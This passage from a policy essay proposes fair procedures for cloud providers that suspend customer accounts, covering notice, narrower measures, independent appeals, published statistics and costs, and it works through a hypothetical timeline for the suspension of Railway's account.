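Without totals, nobody outside the provider can tell whether its cutoffs make anyone safer. In the invented example, the provider could announce that it had suspended 5,945 accounts to prevent abuse. Outsiders would learn only from the appeal results that thousands of those customers had done nothing wrong, and they still would not know how many abusers the software had missed. For outsiders to estimate that number, the provider would have to investigate a random sample of the accounts it had not suspended and publish what it found.

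## What would a fair process for cloud cutoffs look like?

A fair process would let a provider stop real harm within minutes, but would require the provider to switch off as little of the customer's service as possible and put the customer in touch with someone who can reverse a mistake. Some internet companies already do parts of this.

### Answering before the cutoff

Akamai gives many customers time to contest a complaint before its software can restrict their network access. It took an average of five days to act on the notices it received in early 2025, but it restricts child sexual abuse material as soon as it learns of the material (Akamai, 2026).

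This is a good model for disputes where waiting is safe, but five days is far too long for a phishing page. Akamai also doesn't explain who decides when it disagrees with a customer's answer.

Microsoft has a similar step for suspected misuse of the OpenAI models it offers on Azure. According to its *Abuse monitoring*, Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse. The customer can typically explain or fix the problem before a suspension, unless the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. But an automated block can apparently come before any of this. In May 2026 a moderator on Microsoft's help forum told a user with free start-up credits that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the user's AI service because of unusual behaviour. The user had refused to pay for a support plan just to ask about it. Customers should be able to contest a block for free.

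OpenAI distinguishes between warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, and puts an appeal link in the email about each. Customers who can't open a warning or closure email can appeal through a form. OpenAI also handles suspected break-ins separately from misconduct, which makes sense because a break-in victim needs to replace keys, while a customer accused of misconduct needs to contest the accusation. But OpenAI's guide sets no deadline for its decisions.

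### Smaller measures than a full cutoff

One of the milder measures that Goodman has in mind is for an internet provider to temporarily slow down a service whose operator breaks the rules. A cloud provider has more options:

- revoke one access key;
- stop the account from creating new servers;
- limit how much processing power a server can use;
- disconnect one server from the internet but leave it running;
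- block access to one AI model.

Each of these measures has side effects or limits. Revoking a stolen key also breaks any of the customer's own software that uses it. Disconnecting a server takes its website offline but preserves the contents of its memory, which may show how an intruder got in. Limiting processing power makes cryptocurrency mining unprofitable but does little against phishing, which needs hardly any.

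A provider that is unsure can start with a narrow measure and widen it if the harm continues. This fails against an intruder with full control of an account, who can create a new server each time the provider isolates one. In that case the provider has to block the whole account from creating servers, though it can leave the customer's existing ones running.

### A procedure for five kinds of cutoff

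The table sets out a possible procedure that combines practices and proposals from providers, regulators and campaign groups. None of them has proposed it in this form, and the time limits are guesses about what a large provider could manage.

| | First step | Notice | Reasons | Review | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active attack | Isolate the attacking server | At the same moment | The server, the traffic and when it began | Someone new to the case, within 4 hours of an appeal | Its other servers, the logs and a read-only copy of its data |
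| Hijacked account | Revoke the stolen key and stop the intruder's servers | At the same moment | The key, when the misuse began and what the intruder did | Security staff, within 4 hours of the customer's reply | Its own servers, the logs and a restricted login |
| Disputed breach of terms | None during the dispute, if nobody is in danger | 30 days before a cutoff | The clause, the facts and what would fix the breach | Someone new to the case, within 5 working days and before any cutoff | Full service, then 30 days to copy its data |
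| Suspected dangerous AI workload | Question the customer, or pause the workload if the risk is serious | With the question or the pause | The workload, its dates and the rule, but not the detection method | A specialist within 24 hours, then an outside reviewer within 7 days | Its other services, but no copying of the model until the review ends |
| Legal order | Only what the order requires | As soon as the law allows | Who issued the order and what it covers | The provider checks its own reading within 1 working day; a court or agency reviews the order | Everything the order doesn't cover |

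In every case, the notice should go to at least two contacts by two methods, such as email and text message. It should link to an appeal page that works without the customer's cloud login, so that customers can appeal even if the provider has disabled their email address.

#### An active attack

If a server is flooding a hospital's website with traffic, the provider has to cut it off immediately and can hear from the customer only afterwards. The four-hour limit matters most for a working business. For a test server that nobody else uses, the next working day would be soon enough.

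#### A hijacked account

*What if Gmail went down for 7+ days*, a customer's post, accepts that Google should stop malicious traffic but objects to losing the whole project afterwards. It asks for restricted administrator access, a way to replace keys and read logs, clear review times and a named person in charge of the case. The procedure adopts most of this. The provider should first check that the person using the restricted login is the real owner, since the intruder may have the password. It could call a phone number the customer registered well before the break-in.

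The same customer wants Google to review the bill automatically once it confirms a hijacking. That would help people who can't open the console to see what the intruder spent. The customer also asks for better safeguards on keys visible in public apps, so that a stranger can't use them to run expensive AI services. This might prevent some hijackings.

#### A disputed breach

Public Interest Registry (PIR), which runs the .org domain, says customers should get notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to correct the abuse, subject to limits such as law enforcement demands (*Anti-Abuse Policy Appeals Process*). A cloud provider can do the same whenever waiting puts nobody in danger, including for most unpaid bills. If the danger grows during the 30 days, the provider can switch to the faster procedure for attacks.

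A customer that loses the dispute still needs time to move. The European Commission's *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms* (2025) includes optional clauses under which a cloud contract continues until the customer has finished moving, even if the provider has already given notice to end it. But the clauses leave suspension to the main contract, so a provider could still cut off service while the contract continues. They may also be too generous to customers acting in bad faith, since one that never finished moving could apparently keep its contract until a court intervened. A fixed period is simpler, but it only helps if the customer can reach its data during that time.

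The draft has a better rule for contracts between makers of connected products and their users. A maker that withholds data to protect its trade secrets must preserve the data until the two sides agree on safeguards or an authority or court orders the maker to hand it over. The maker normally pays for the storage, but the user pays if they caused the problem by failing to protect the secrets. Cloud providers could split the cost of storing a suspended customer's data in the same way, and delete none of it while an appeal is open.

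#### A suspected dangerous AI workload

The signals a provider can see are often ambiguous. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations, molecular modelling or financial modelling, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Setting a lower limit on compute wouldn't solve this. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for harmful campaigns using small AI models with that needed for ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer service calls. It concluded that a limit low enough to block the attacks would disrupt many legitimate projects.

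A provider should respond to an ambiguous signal by questioning the customer, and should pause service only if it has stronger evidence or the customer refuses to answer. The customer can't copy the model during a pause, so the seven-day deadline matters to an innocent developer.

Some customers provoke harmful behaviour on purpose to find flaws in AI systems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Without warning or justification, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing work. The paper recommends that AI companies review research proposals in advance, offer transparent appeals and reinstate researchers who acted in good faith. A cloud provider could also let customers register such work. A reviewer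 could then compare the registered description with what the customer did, but registration shouldn't guarantee immunity, since an attacker can also claim to be doing research.

#### A legal order

The provider usually can't overturn an order, but it can correct its own interpretation of the order, as Microsoft did within days in Nayara's case. If the order forbids notice, the provider should record when the secrecy ends and tell the customer then.

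### Does the reviewer have to be independent?

Customer service staff at companies that register domain names often help decide abuse cases. Some of these companies therefore let customers appeal to an internal ombudsman who took no part in the decision, according to a document on the community site of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. This is probably the best arrangement for urgent appeals, because an internal reviewer can make a binding decision and already has access to the company's systems. An outside body would first have to obtain and understand the evidence, which could take days.

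But an internal reviewer still works for the company. PIR, which runs the .org domain, also offers customers an outside appeal, which Cimbolic describes in *A Responsible Domain Industry Needs a Responsible Registrant Appeals Process*. The customer first asks PIR to reconsider, at no charge. PIR has reversed several suspensions at this stage, for example because an intruder had taken over the domain. If PIR refuses, the customer can take the case to a neutral dispute resolution company, which charges $1,200. PIR pays $700 and the customer pays $500, which PIR refunds if the customer wins.

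The fee discourages hopeless appeals. If *p* is the customer's chance of winning, the expected cost of appealing is $500 × (1 − *p*). A customer with an 80% chance expects to pay $100, while a spammer with a 2% chance expects to pay $490. But both must pay $500 up front, which could be more than a small charity spends on hosting in a year. A provider should be able to waive the fee for such customers.

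Domain Name Wire reported that PIR, the .org registry, suspended about 6,500 domains in 2019, nearly all for technical abuse such as spam. Large cloud providers may well suspend far more accounts, but only customers who had lost an internal appeal would reach the outside body. That body could concentrate on terminations, long suspensions and paused AI projects.

Goodman warns that companies are unlikely to fund a powerful outside body voluntarily, so a regulator could require providers to fund one jointly and set its rules of access. Without such a requirement, a provider could at least commit in its contract to obey the outside body's decision.

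### Can someone else see the secret evidence?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, can't let the public check its evidence, so outsiders inspect its work in private. The IWF says the team that visited in November 2022 included a retired High Court judge and a director of the cybersecurity company NCC Group. Someone reviewing cloud cutoffs would need the same mix of legal and technical knowledge.

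These inspectors spent two days examining how the charity works, which is different from deciding whether it treated a particular person fairly. An earlier human rights audit, also on the Internet Watch Foundation's site, recommended making a retired judge the final point of appeal in any dispute over content and holding inspections at least every two years. The inspection before the 2022 one was in 2019, so even a willing organisation can fall behind on outside checks.

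A confidential reviewer of cloud cutoffs, like Britain's financial ombudsman, could see evidence that the customer may not, and question the customer without revealing it. For example, the reviewer could ask for ownership records without saying that an informant had linked the customer to a sanctioned company. The customer would then get a written result and as much of the reasoning as secrecy allowed. The reviewer might still miss a mistake by not thinking to ask about it. If the evidence came from an intelligence agency, the reviewer would also need security clearance.

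A reviewer can publish the results of appeals even when the evidence must stay secret. Open Rights Group's *Informal Censorship* criticises the IWF for not publishing its appeal findings, and asks for the number of internal and external appeals, their outcomes and the reasoning behind particular decisions. A cloud reviewer could publish all of these with names and sensitive details removed.

### Which figures should providers publish?

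PIR promises to publish figures on its anti-abuse actions (PIR), and Anthropic already publishes bans, appeals and reversals. The most useful additions for a cloud provider would be:

- cutoffs by ground, and by whether the provider blocked a key, a server or a whole account;
- how many began with software, and how many a person approved beforehand;
- reversals after an appeal, and reversals the provider made without one;
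- the typical wait for a decision and for full restoration, and the wait that the slowest 10% of customers faced;
- the error rate in a random sample of cutoffs, including those that nobody appealed.

Reviewing a random sample of 400 cutoffs would take one person about ten weeks, at an hour per case. If 10% of them turn out to be wrong, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400), or three percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 7% and 13%. An outsider should choose the cases, and the provider should sample large business accounts separately, since throwaway accounts outnumber them so heavily that a single sample would include too few.

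### What would it cost?

A provider with millions of free accounts can't investigate every one by hand, but most suspended users never appeal. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), users appealed only about 3.5% of the company's bans in the first half of 2026. If a person spent 15 minutes on each of those 398,000 appeals, that would take 99,500 hours, or about 110 full-time staff for six months. At $50 an hour, it would cost roughly $5 million, which is significant but manageable for a company of Anthropic's size. Many appeals probably need less than 15 minutes.

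Smaller providers could set longer deadlines for free accounts. Free users should still get a specific automated explanation and one review by a person, perhaps within a week. No AI Lockout, an anonymous user campaign, asks for "a real review, a real reason, and a way back", and providers can offer all three without a four-hour deadline.

Spammers could flood the system with appeals, especially if AI writes them. A provider can group appeals from linked accounts and let each customer add evidence to one open case instead of filing another. Spammers would gain little in cases of attack or fraud, because the restriction would stay in place during the appeal. Disputed breaches are easier to exploit, because the customer keeps its service while it argues. The 30 days should therefore go only to customers whose identity the provider has verified, and a customer that repeats the same breach shouldn't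 get them again.

### Delay and unequal treatment

Providers may worry about being sued for harm a customer causes during the notice period. The worry is reasonable for illegal content, because in the EU a hosting company can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such content and doesn't act quickly. The procedure doesn't require providers to leave illegal content online. For other breaches, lawmakers could protect providers that followed a published procedure in good faith.

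Financial incentives favour cutting customers off because standard contracts make a mistaken suspension cheap for the provider. A modest penalty for missed deadlines would help, such as a refund of ten days' fees for each day an appeal runs late. This wouldn't cover a shop's lost sales, but it would give the provider's managers a reason to hire enough reviewers.

Large customers would probably still get better treatment, because they have account managers and can negotiate. Some difference is justified. Railway's users run around ten million services, programming interfaces and databases, TechRadar reported, so suspending it does more damage than suspending a hobbyist. But how much a customer spends is a poor measure of that damage. A clinic paying $200 a month should be able to show that patients depend on its server and get the same protection. The deadlines should apply to everyone in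 the same position, whatever support plan they have bought.

### Railway's case, with times

Railway's suspension is a useful test because Khanduri and De Arkland recorded what happened minute by minute. Google hasn't said what its software detected, so everything in the middle column of the table is invented, including the assumption that 12 of Railway's servers were in contact with a mining service.

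| Time (UTC) | Under the procedure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May, 22:10 | Software detects the traffic. It may not suspend an account on which so many others depend, so it limits the 12 servers' processing power | Railway's alarms go off |
| 22:12 | Railway's engineers get an email and an automated call naming the servers, the traffic and the rule | Railway is still looking for the cause |
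| 22:22 | Railway replies that it is investigating | Railway files an urgent ticket about the suspended account |
| 22:50 | Railway removes a user who was mining on 11 servers. It contests the twelfth, which was running a security test | The account is back, but the servers are off and the disks unreachable |
| 23:30 | A reviewer new to the case confirms that the mining has stopped, accepts the explanation and lifts the limits | Some disks are back, but the network is down |
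| 20 May, 06:14 | The 12 servers have been back to normal for almost seven hours | Railway ends the recovery and starts monitoring |
| 21 May | Google sends a final written decision, counts one of the 12 restrictions as a mistake and adjusts its software | Railway is back online |

Cryptocurrency mining mostly wastes money, so Google could start with a mild response. If Railway hadn't replied, Google could have called a second contact and disconnected the 12 servers the next day. If the servers had instead been attacking a hospital, Google would have disconnected them all at 22:10. Users of those servers would have lost service, but Railway's other users would probably have noticed nothing. Suspending the whole account would have needed a senior employee's approval.

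The procedure would have worked much less well if one of the 12 servers had held the directory that Railway's proxies used to find its customers' software. Slowing or disconnecting that server could have caused much of the same outage, and Google might have had no way to know that it was critical. Customers could reduce this risk by labelling a few critical servers in advance. Except during an attack, the provider would then call the customer before slowing or disconnecting a labelled server. Miners might label their servers as critical too, so the provider would have to limit the number of labels and check them.
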